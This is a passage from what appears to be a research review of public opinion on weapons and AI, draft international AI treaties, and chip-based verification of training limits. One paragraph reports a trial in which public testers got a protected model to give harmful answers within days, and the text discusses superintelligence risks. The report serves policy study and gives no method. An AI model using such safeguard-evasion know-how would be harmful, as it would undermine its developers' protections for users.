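Supporters and opponents of all three historical regimes made moral arguments, but history cannot show what people would have accepted without those arguments. Survey experiments can partly test this. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group slightly different information, such as an extra sentence about a treaty, and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the information. The best-developed experiments concern weapons, torture and the laws of war. Polls on AI mostly measure what people want, without testing what would change their minds.

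### Nuclear and chemical strikes

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some scholars credit a moral taboo. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested whether Americans hold one. Respondents read a fictional news report about a terrorist laboratory in Syria that was building a nuclear bomb. The president could destroy it with nuclear or conventional missiles, and either would kill about the same number of civilians. The researchers varied the conventional missiles' chance of success. Fewer than a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both kinds of missile were equally likely to work, but about half preferred it when the conventional missiles were only half as likely to work. Those who objected seemed mainly to fear that other countries might follow the precedent and use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

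In a follow-up study, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino described a war in which the United States could either invade Iran and lose 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. Nearly 60 percent of Americans surveyed said they would approve of the bombing, even in a version where it killed two million civilians.

These answers are not fixed, however. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports experiments run since 2019 on variations of the same scenario, and concludes that people have no general approach to nuclear weapons in war. Much depends on the context and the person. In an experiment summarised by the War Prevention Initiative, vivid information about the effects of a nuclear attack lowered Americans' support for one, on both moral and self-interested grounds. Many people needed that reminder before moral concern affected their judgment.

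In two experiments, Smetana and Vranka (2021), *How moral foundations shape public approval of nuclear, chemical, and conventional strikes*, compared approval of the three kinds of strike, varied what respondents learned about deaths on each side, and measured respondents' moral values. Psychologists who study "moral foundations" distinguish concern for harm and fairness from "binding" values such as loyalty, respect for authority and purity. Respondents disliked chemical strikes more than nuclear or conventional ones, but their moral values were related to their approval in much the same way for all three. This suggests that moral values shape people's views of military strikes in general more than their views of a particular forbidden weapon.

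Moral values can also increase support for violence. *Greater Goods*, by Rathbun and Stein, argues that group loyalty and a belief in retribution are moral values too, and applies this to nuclear weapons. So a campaigner can persuade people that an issue is moral without persuading them to favour restraint.

A newer experiment, described in Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, varied civilian deaths, the chance of success and the type of weapon. Respondents preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. Smetana and Vranka had found chemical weapons less acceptable than nuclear ones, perhaps because their scenario involved a small nuclear weapon and a terrorist camp. In the newer study, the type of weapon mattered even when deaths and effectiveness were equal,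 which purely practical judgment would not explain. The experiments suggest that many people feel a moral aversion to certain weapons, but that many of them set it aside when the military stakes are high enough.

### People who hide their view

Some respondents may also overstate their objections to avoid admitting that they would accept the use of gas. In *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons*, Blair, Chu and Schwartz (2022) used list experiments to estimate how many do. In a typical list experiment, people in one group see four statements and report only how many they agree with. People in another group see the same four plus a sensitive one. If the first group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the second with 2.3, about 30 percent support the sensitive statement, although nobody has revealed a personal answer. If only 17 percent support it when asked directly, the other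 13 percent are hiding their view.

In three such experiments, between 10 and 17 percent of Americans hid their real view of chemical weapons. With 500 people in each group, each estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, so the agreement between the three results is more informative than any one figure.

A norm can restrain people who do not believe in it, as long as they expect others to disapprove of violations. But a norm that depends on this expectation may collapse faster than one would predict from polls. According to a 2022 article from the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, a security shock could lead the United States to break the chemical weapons ban, as the attacks of September 2001 led it to weaken the norm against torture.

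### Does a treaty change minds?

In *Preferences and Compliance with International Law*, Chilton and Linos reviewed about a decade of experiments on legal duty. Researchers typically told some respondents that a policy would break international law, or that the UN supported it. In the American studies, this moved support towards compliance by 4 to 20 percentage points. For example, in *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013), Geoffrey Wallace surveyed 2,817 Americans. Those told that torture would violate the country's legal commitments were about 6 points less likely to support it. In a second survey of 6,101 people, a precisely worded ban moved opinion by 8 points.

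Another of the reviewed experiments, by Adam Chilton, compared legal and moral arguments about conduct in war. He recruited 1,813 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. An argument based on the laws of war reduced support for breaking them by 12 points. Adding a moral argument made no further difference, but telling people that the enemy had also committed to follow the law increased the effect to 16 points. If this held for AI, American voters would care more about whether China had accepted the same limits than about whether an AI race was wrong. But this is only one study, and the laws of war already have moral content that respondents may have taken for granted.

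Treaties can also make people more willing to punish other countries. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz asked 708 Americans about countries that pollute the climate. Support for trade sanctions was 14 points higher, and support for public shaming 11 points higher, when the polluter had broken a treaty it had signed. A treaty might therefore make it easier for a government to impose the penalties that Barrett's theory calls for, even if they do some harm to its own citizens.

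Results vary much more outside the United States. The table lists experiments from Chilton and Linos's review that each involved about 800 to 2,000 people.

| Country | What respondents learned | Shift towards international law |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Limiting entry for refugees would break the law | 9 points |
| India | The same | 5 points |
| Australia | The same | 3 points, possibly chance |
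| India | The government broke the law when repressing opponents | 8 points |
| Argentina | The same | None |
| Israel | The same | 4 points against |
| Turkey | The country's refugee policy broke the law | 6 points against |
| Kyrgyzstan | An international criminal investigation would take place at home | 10 points against |

Chilton and Linos note that in the last three countries, international law was already politically contested, and nationalist leaders had come out against it. In such countries, a legal argument can sound like foreign interference. This matters for AI because American officials have publicly rejected global governance of it.

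*Strategies of Contestation* tested several ways governments can respond when critics accuse them of breaking a treaty, using an experiment on violations of the torture, trade and chemical weapons rules. It found that governments can soften the public reaction and even use an accusation to their advantage, but what their supporters want in foreign policy limits how far they can do this.

Nobody has fully explained why legal arguments work where they do. In Chilton's study of solitary confinement, legal arguments made respondents more likely to think that the practice fell short of international standards. The study found no sign that people changed their minds because they valued keeping promises or had come to see the practice as immoral. Some respondents may have known about the law beforehand, which would make the effect of legal arguments look smaller than it is.

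### Polls on AI

Most of the well-known polls on advanced AI come from organisations that want stricter rules. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports its survey of 1,007 likely American voters on 10 and 11 June. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* covers an earlier poll by the institute. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, published *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) on the views of American adults. In Britain, the polling company YouGov ran a survey in January 2025 for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities).

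| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Mandatory safety standards or no regulation? | 78 percent to 8 percent |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Mandatory standards or a ban on more powerful systems? | 66 percent to 21 percent |
| PC Gamer, on the earlier poll | Should regulation aim to actively prevent superintelligence? | 63 percent yes, 16 percent no |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds in favour |
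| ControlAI, 2025 (Britain) | Outlaw AI that is smarter than humans? | 60 percent in favour |

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. Most Americans agreed when asked only whether regulation should prevent superintelligence, but only about a fifth chose a ban when mandatory standards were the other option. The questions differ and people may have changed their minds between the polls, but the gap most likely arose because the second question offered a less drastic way to be safe. The phrase "until safety is proven" has a similar effect, because it groups people who distrust the technology with people who only want it tested first. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30 percent of Americans want superhuman AI never to be developed.

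The AI Policy Institute took some precautions against leading its respondents. Its main questions included the argument against regulation, and its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) examines whether preferences hold when the wording changes. But "safety standards" is an attractive phrase, and people who support such standards may have different ones in mind. The Future of Life Institute states its own position openly. *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* describes a clear disconnect between AI companies' aims and the public's wishes, and encourages independent researchers to run more surveys.

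A survey by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, produced results similar to the campaigners' polls. In *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), respondents found the argument that regulation may harm innovation fairly convincing, but majorities in both parties still favoured five proposals for regulating AI in the United States. They also favoured an international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. This result does measure support for a treaty, but one about a use of AI that is easy to picture as cruel. A limit on training general-purpose models would be more abstract and could cause American companies to lose their lead.

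Respondents to the Future of Life Institute's survey named international scientific organisations among their top choices to decide how advanced AI develops. This suggests that many Americans are not hostile to international oversight in principle, though they might still object to foreign inspectors in American data centres.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers public support for limits plausible in the United States and Britain but calls the data for most countries sparse. The Chinese public seems more optimistic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos interviews people online, so its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country's population. The question was also about products, and people who like AI products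 may still want limits on dangerous systems.

### Extinction, jobs and rivals

In a 2025 study, headlines about AI catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms from AI. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Respondents worried more about present harms than about catastrophe throughout. The study tested critics' objection that campaigners for an AI treaty, who often talk about human extinction, distract people from harms that AI is already causing. It measured concern, which may not turn into support for a treaty.

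Jobs are a more familiar worry. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 1,330 US citizens in February and March. Among those with jobs, 41 percent were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, including half of the Democrats and about a third of the Republicans. In the same survey, 49 percent opposed new data centres in their area and 21 percent supported them. These concerns have the short, visible chain from cause to victim that Keck and Sikkink found in successful campaigns. But governments could address unemployment and electricity bills through national or local rules, without any agreement with China.

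A national security framing could help a treaty by persuading people that no country is safe while others build dangerous systems, or hurt it by persuading them that their own country has to build those systems first. The experiments in *Just business?*, with American and Russian respondents, suggest that the harmful reaction comes easily. Respondents readily condemned an adversary in moral terms, and the researchers found this hard to prevent. In one experiment, the adversary was a fictional state developing nuclear weapons. Leaders who call a rival's AI programme evil may therefore find it harder to defend a later deal with that rival.

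The terms of an agreement can matter as much to public support as the argument for it. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve asked people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States to choose between hypothetical climate agreements. People preferred agreements that cost them less, shared the costs fairly, included more countries and imposed a small penalty on violators. The same may be true of AI, since a country that holds back alone on AI also gains little if others continue. If so, a poll that omits which countries have joined and what compliance costs will be a poor measure of support for an actual treaty.

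### From approval to pressure

Governments can ignore opinions that don't affect how people vote. Chilton and Linos point out that raising support for a policy from 20 to 30 percent may do little to sway a government. A ten-point rise would matter more if it created a majority, but only if voters cared enough about the issue to punish a leader over it. People can also support a treaty in a survey without bearing the job losses, expense or loss of military advantage it may bring.

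Opinions on unfamiliar subjects are also easy to change. In an experiment on trade, the political scientist Stephen Chaudoin found that news of a treaty violation mostly affected people without firm views. Few people have firm views on an AI treaty, so a campaign could probably win support quickly and then lose it just as fast when companies or officials argued against it.

The samples also limit the conclusions, because the United States is the only country where researchers have run experiments on many topics, and a binding regime would also need China. Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections, though Chilton and Linos cite research suggesting that leaders in one-party states can face political consequences at home for unpopular foreign policy. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise official policy, so list experiments would probably be more informative there than direct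 questions.

### Did publics or elites make the norms?

Many of the norms in the historical cases began with small groups of officials, lawyers and executives. Diplomats wrote the 1899 ban on gas shells, and Nixon gave up germ weapons on the advice of his officials. The nuclear experiments indirectly support this view. If much of the American public would approve of nuclear strikes, public morality is unlikely to be the main reason there have been none since 1945. Leaders' convictions or fear of retaliation would better explain the absence of strikes. Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* reports substantial differences between elites and the public, so a poll of citizens is a poor guide to what officials would do.

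*Nuclear Shibboleths* calls this survey literature theoretically problematic and argues that it hinders understanding of why states have not used nuclear weapons. One difficulty is that a norm can hold among governments even if most citizens have never thought about it. Another is that respondents answer alone, without the public debate that would precede a real decision. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* makes this point about the Iran experiment, in which the fictional military chiefs gave no advice. In reality, foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a nuclear strike as soon as anyone seriously proposed one, and many voters would take their cue from them.

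Elites pay attention to what they think the public will tolerate. Schwartz (2024) quotes an early Cold War assessment that Americans would probably rally behind a nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but that many more people abroad, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt it was just. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo found direct evidence in experiments published in 2020, in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use military force when they learned that the public supported it. In the dispute over HIV drugs, protests in rich countries helped persuade drug companies and the US government to give way.

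Public opinion seems mostly to have limited elites or put pressure on them at particular moments, while officials and experts wrote the rules. If so, American voters are unlikely to be the main obstacle to an AI treaty, since most already say they want strict safety rules. But the campaign over HIV drugs had patients voters could see and a specific demand that governments could meet immediately. Until the campaign for an AI treaty has something comparable, a president who refuses to sign one will probably lose few votes over it.

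## Draft AI treaties and the precedents they borrow

Since 2023, researchers have published draft treaties that spell out what governments would have to do, which polls on pauses, bans and safety standards have not specified. Under these drafts, states could audit the largest models, forbid training above a certain size, certify each other's regulators and restrict trade with uncertified countries, or agree on principles first and add specific duties later.

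### Audits above a compute threshold

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and outlines a "conditional AI safety treaty". The treaty would let developers keep building larger models as long as government auditors found the risk acceptable.

The audits would start at a compute threshold. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, and regulators can count the operations before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest a threshold of 10²¹ operations, while the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵, 10,000 times as many, which matches a threshold in the EU's AI Act. Scholefield and colleagues would have AI safety institutes set the threshold. These are the government bodies that test advanced models in Britain, the United States, Japan and elsewhere.

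The institutes would test each model above the threshold repeatedly during its development, with access to its internal workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and risk management. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government would have to make the developer pause. Cloud companies would report how much computing power their customers use. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models.

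One precedent for draft AI treaties is the regulation of dangerous industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the chance of core damage at a reactor below one in 10,000 per year. AI testers cannot yet produce numbers like that, and Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. A worrying test result does not prove danger either, because, as the researcher Luca Righetti points out, a model that answers biology questions well may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

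Auditors from rival countries could therefore read the same result differently. Each institute might also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on its own country's models, so China would have to accept an American institute's verdict on American models, and the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on Chinese models. The outline includes no penalty for a government that ignores a bad audit. This is a serious gap because enforcement was the only design choice that showed promise outside trade and finance in Hoffman and colleagues' review.

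### A cap on training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a much stricter treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their draft forbids training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, requires approval and monitoring for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. The cap is low enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which used about four times as much.

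The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of its executive council. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, a common type of AI chip, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their rated speed, they would take about two weeks to perform 10²² operations but about four years to perform 10²⁴, so a single unmonitored cluster could not break the cap quickly.

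Better training methods could still make the cap ineffective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would fit under the cap in about two years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable. Coalition members would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training used only approved techniques. Scher and colleagues say research bans are normally a bad idea, but they think limiting chips alone would fail.

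The draft is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It promises members the benefits of safe AI and denies outsiders the chips they would need for dangerous AI. It goes further than the NPT on enforcement, because members must help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop superintelligence anywhere. Those efforts would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting a project. Scher and colleagues justify this by arguing that the world has survived exceptions to the NPT, such as North Korea's bomb, but would not survive one country developing superintelligence.

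However, the NPT is a poor precedent for the hardest part of the plan, which is asking the two leading AI powers to stop first and give up the most. The NPT let the superpowers keep their weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent because the largest owners of chemical weapons destroyed their stocks, but they no longer thought they needed them. Scher and colleagues accept that a precedent shows only that states can adopt a mechanism, not that it will work. They also say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

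### Certified countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose that national governments inspect companies. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not firms, by checking whether each country's regulation met common standards. Governments would license the training of large models, with a suggested threshold of 10²⁴ operations, and computing providers could turn away unlicensed developers.

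Participating states would pressure others to join by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, also raises the possibility of refusing to export AI chips to those countries. To be certified, a country would have to restrict trade with uncertified countries, so staying out would become more costly with each new member.

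The design resembles civil aviation, where an international organisation audits national regulators, and the Financial Action Task Force's evaluations of controls on money laundering. It also copies the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol, and of the four designs it follows Barrett's advice about incentives most closely. But this ban would be harder to enforce, because customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs but can't tell by inspecting a car whether an uncertified model helped design it. As with the gray list, the threat of a ban is also weakest against the countries that matter most, since few governments would want to give up American software. Military AI falls outside the scheme, so a state could move its most dangerous project to its defence ministry.

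### Principles first, protocols later

A framework convention would postpone the most difficult bargaining. Singapore's proposal at the UN takes this form, and the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas have made the academic case for such a convention. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Villalobos and Maas worry that separate treaties on separate AI problems would fragment the law. A framework could contain firm duties where governments have the will and the technical knowledge, and looser ones elsewhere. A group led by Duncan Cass-Beggs lists nine possible protocols on sharing AI's benefits, reducing its risks and deciding how to govern it.

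The environmental precedents had different results. The ozone convention led to binding limits on CFCs within two years. Governments agreed on the climate convention in 1992 and, in 1997, on the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding targets for rich countries. But the United States never ratified the protocol, and world emissions kept rising. Both efforts used the same legal form, so the difference came mainly from cheap substitutes for CFCs and leading states' willingness to act on ozone.

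Villalobos and Maas try to prevent a stall by listing the planned protocols in the convention, with timelines for negotiating them. They would also set up the institution and its means of verification at the start and offer market access as a reward for joining. The NPT's disarmament promise had no deadline, which suggests that they are right to want dates. But a date cannot make a reluctant government sign a protocol, and even two years is a long time in AI development.

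| Design | Duty | Trigger | Checker | Penalty | Main precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits (Scholefield and colleagues) | Have large models audited and pause those with unacceptable risk | Training above a threshold that safety institutes set | Safety institutes, plus accredited private auditors | The developer must pause; none named for states | Safety regulation of nuclear power and other dangerous industries |
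| Training cap (Scher and colleagues) | Prevent large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Monitoring from 10²² operations, a ban above 10²⁴ | A technical body with inspectors, plus national intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then possible disruption of the project | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Certification (Trager and colleagues) | Regulate civilian AI to a common standard and restrict trade with uncertified countries | Licences for training above a suggested 10²⁴ operations | An international organisation that audits countries | Loss of trade in AI products and possibly chips | Civil aviation, money-laundering rules |
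| Framework convention | Accept general aims, then negotiate protocols | Joining, then each protocol's own terms | An institution that the convention creates | Left to the protocols; market access as a reward | Ozone and climate conventions |

### What scholars took from history

Wasil and colleagues studied five international arrangements for lessons that AI negotiators could use: the International Atomic Energy Agency; the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons; the Biological Weapons Convention; the START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons; and the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about forty states coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology. They conclude that an AI agreement will probably need strong verification, rules that can adapt to new technology, and shared benefits to attract members.

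On the International Atomic Energy Agency's 35-member board, 13 seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the wider membership elects the other 22 for two years. This gives the leading states influence without letting them run the agency alone. Under New START, a joint commission handled disputes but could act only if the United States and Russia agreed. That worked until Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year. The Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls also works by consensus, and other members have accused Russia of blocking updates to its control lists. An AI council that needed both American and Chinese consent could deadlock in the same way, and its rules would go out of date faster.

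*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In reply to the common criticism that the two technologies are too different to compare, Hatz argues that many authors use the comparison as a warning or a source of ideas, which does not require close similarity. The Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that a rival will reject any scheme that locks in another country's lead. In one of the reviewed works, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once each superpower was vulnerable to the other's weapons, and that the AI powers have no comparable understanding of what would keep them both safe.

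Many of the reviewed authors doubt that an "IAEA for AI" would work, because software spreads and changes much faster than nuclear material. The comparison works best for physical inputs. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few suppliers, so governments can restrict them, but chips emit no radiation for inspectors to detect. The review left out works that made no recommendations or engaged too little with nuclear history, so it probably underrepresents scholars who think the comparison is a waste of time.

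*Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that nobody has both the power and the wish to build a global regime. Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, was reviewing a book by Maas on the architecture of AI governance. He found more than 400 uses of "we" in its 600 pages and no mention of an architect. In his view, "we" hides the differences between governments, which control markets and chips, and companies, which decide what to build and when to release it.

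Governments have so far bound themselves more readily than they have bound companies. In the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact, they committed to keep their digital laws in line with human rights law, but only called on technology companies to respect those rights. Participation is also uneven. The UN estimated that year that seven countries had joined all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives and that a hundred others had joined none. Chesterman says that major institutions are usually created after disasters, as the UN was after the Second World War.

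The historical cases support Chesterman's emphasis on power. The United States and its companies pushed through the patent agreement, and the two superpowers built the nuclear regime. But Chesterman acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol came before most of the harm it was meant to prevent, so a disaster is not always necessary. Binding agreements probably do need powerful states to create them, and for frontier AI only the United States and China, acting together, could do that.

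### Relaxing or ending a treaty

Governments might be more willing to accept limits if they knew when the limits would end. Finke looked for guidance in eight earlier cases, from the 1922 naval treaty to the Paris climate agreement. None defined what would show that the treaty had met its goal and was no longer needed. They mostly set rules for a state that wants to leave early.

Finke assumes a cap on training like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft, with the NATO countries and China as members. Members would raise the cap once they had met a "relaxation condition". A good condition would track risk, be easy to verify, leave states enough freedom and have worked before. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify but does not track risk, and companies could spend the months before it preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be little evidence that larger models,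 not yet built, would be safe.

Measuring progress in safety research would be more accurate, but a safety measure can appear to pass a test too soon. In one trial, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

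Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it that cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. Members would have to agree to the conditions, and if they could not, they might extend the treaty for two years or end it. This avoids a dispute at the start, but a dissatisfied power could easily get out of the treaty by rejecting every condition and then refusing the extension. Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen subset of members could be enough, though neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept a subset that left it out.

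Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke derives this period from a scenario in which a country outside the treaty has obtained enough chips for a training run at the cap and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest planned construction of a very large centre takes 12 months, but one company finished a frontier facility in about four. If members had to wait much longer than four months, the other country could catch up while the treaty still restricted them.

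The four-month notice period for withdrawal is short. About 72 percent of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites have longer ones. The Paris Agreement requires a year and the 1922 naval treaty two years, though the NPT requires only three months. A short period protects members from outsiders but leaves them more exposed to each other, because a member with idle data centres could give notice and start a huge training run four months later. If members could track chips well enough to detect an outsider's project early, they could accept a longer period. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

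### How frontier AI differs from earlier technologies

Critics of these analogies repeatedly cite six differences: AI has civilian benefits, private developers build it, rivals are separated by only a narrow lead, people disagree about the risk, the technology changes quickly, and models are easy to copy.

Frontier AI could bring much larger civilian benefits than nuclear or chemical technology. Finke expects signatories to believe that unrestricted development would raise economic growth substantially for years, so they might forgo new medicines and higher incomes under a cap. Defenders of a cap reply that earlier treaties also separated good uses from bad ones. The chemical weapons ban, for example, still allows chlorine for water treatment. Scher and colleagues would keep today's models in use and allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But a single training run can give a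 model both useful and dangerous abilities, so a cap would block both. Audits would sacrifice fewer benefits because they block only the models that fail.

Whether a cap is worth the loss depends on how much safer the delay makes the world. Suppose unrestricted development has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. A pause that cut this to 2 percent could be worth a great sacrifice, but a pause in which safety research made no progress would require the same sacrifice and only postpone the danger. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) finds this part of the case underdeveloped in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that Scher and colleagues take as their starting point. The book argues at length that superintelligence would be fatal, but it argues much less fully that a treaty is the best remedy or that states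 need it now.

Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, whereas governments built the bomb. But private companies also make most of the world's chemicals, and governments admit inspectors to their plants, so private ownership is a smaller obstacle to a treaty than it seems. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than chemical companies, and they are based in a handful of countries. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June 2026, the company complied. The harder problem is that governments may not want to restrain these companies because, as Chesterman notes, so much of the economy now depends on their success. Some executives might welcome restraint. At the 2026 World Economic Forum, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace but were concerned that an international agreement might not be feasible.

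Finke uses an estimate that American models are only about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A country that paused alone, or that trusted a rival who cheated, could quickly fall behind. Hatz also describes a model by Eoghan Stafford and colleagues in which closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. But a leader who expects to lose the lead soon gives up less by stopping. American officials had less reason to give up the bomb in 1946 because they expected a long monopoly. A narrow lead therefore gives both sides a reason to want a deal, if each can check that the other has stopped.

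Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the destructive power of nuclear weapons was clear after Hiroshima. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10 percent or more, but most put it lower. Scher and colleagues reply that governments regulate nuclear plants to prevent accidents that are much less likely, and that states could support a halt for different reasons, such as unemployment or terrorism. Such support might be enough to get a treaty signed, but governments that joined for different reasons would probably disagree about when it had achieved its purpose. Finke tries to solve this problem.

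AI also changes faster than diplomats negotiate, and a threshold chosen this year may be obsolete by the time the treaty enters into force. Treaties can delegate such details, as the chemical weapons ban does with its lists of chemicals. Miotti and Wasil propose that members review the compute threshold every year, and other researchers think it may need changing every few months. This works only if no single member can block an update, and rivals are reluctant to give up a veto.

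Finally, unlike uranium, a model can be copied in minutes. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project despite wartime security, and a stolen model would be more useful than a stolen blueprint because the thief could run it at once. The best answer is to prevent dangerous models from being trained by controlling chips, since training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Chip controls can't remove models that people have already downloaded, however. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a catastrophic model existed, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be far more intrusive. They use this to argue for acting early.

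### Who would hold the power

A treaty strong enough to stop superintelligence could itself be dangerous. Scher and colleagues' draft would gather AI chips in monitored buildings, track researchers and give the leading role to two governments. Some other proposals would let an international laboratory build models forbidden to everyone else, which would put the most powerful technology in one place. Scholefield and colleagues reject that exemption. Poorer countries could also see the arrangement as a second NPT, in which a few states write rules for the rest.

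Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, one to ten people might control it, with little public oversight. They suggest safeguards for their plan, such as narrow legal powers and control by several countries.

This reply is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon without a treaty. If it is decades away or impossible, people would live under the surveillance and gain little from it. The reply also compares the cap only with an unrestricted race, leaving out milder treaties. Audits or certification would create fewer new powers over researchers and chip owners, but companies could keep moving towards the systems that Scher and colleagues fear.

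## Technical evidence on verifying AI rules

Rivals are unlikely to accept a cap on training or a duty to pause unless each can check what the other is doing. Most of the proposed checks concern chips, because thousands of them running together for months are much harder to hide than a finished model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks for inspectors: following new chips from the factory into monitored buildings, finding existing undeclared chips, and making sure that monitored chips do only what the rules allow.

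### Records on the chip

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) describes how one government could check another country's training runs without seeing its models. Each chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would interrupt the chip at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights in its memory. The chip would then store a hash of the copy, a short code calculated from the data. Nobody can work out the weights from the hash, but the owner cannot later pass off different weights as the originals, because they would produce a different hash.

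The developer would also keep a transcript of each training run, containing the data, settings and several intermediate versions of the model. When inspectors found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce the transcript of the run it came from. Computers would rerun parts of the training to test whether the transcript was genuine. A genuine transcript would show how much computation and what kind of data the run used.

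Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a month to push a training run past the limit. If each chip saves a record every ten days on average, about 95 percent of the 1,000 will hold an incriminating record by the end of the month. A randomly chosen chip then has a 0.95 percent chance of exposing the run. If inspectors examine 240 chips, their chance of finding at least one such record is

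1 − (1 − 0.0095)²⁴⁰ ≈ 90 percent

Shavit estimated that catching any training run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within a month would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips worldwide and 1,000 chip inspections per inspector each year. The number of inspectors would have to grow with the world's computing power.

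Shavit presented this as a list of problems to solve, and some are still unsolved. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features the design needs. Chips that train AI also run other heavy calculations, such as climate models, and inspectors had no reliable way to tell these uses apart.

### Counting chips

New chips are the easiest part to control because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest circuits, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think treaty members could already track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building, and could halt production if tracking failed, but they considered only what is technically possible. China would also have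 to admit inspectors to its own chip factories.

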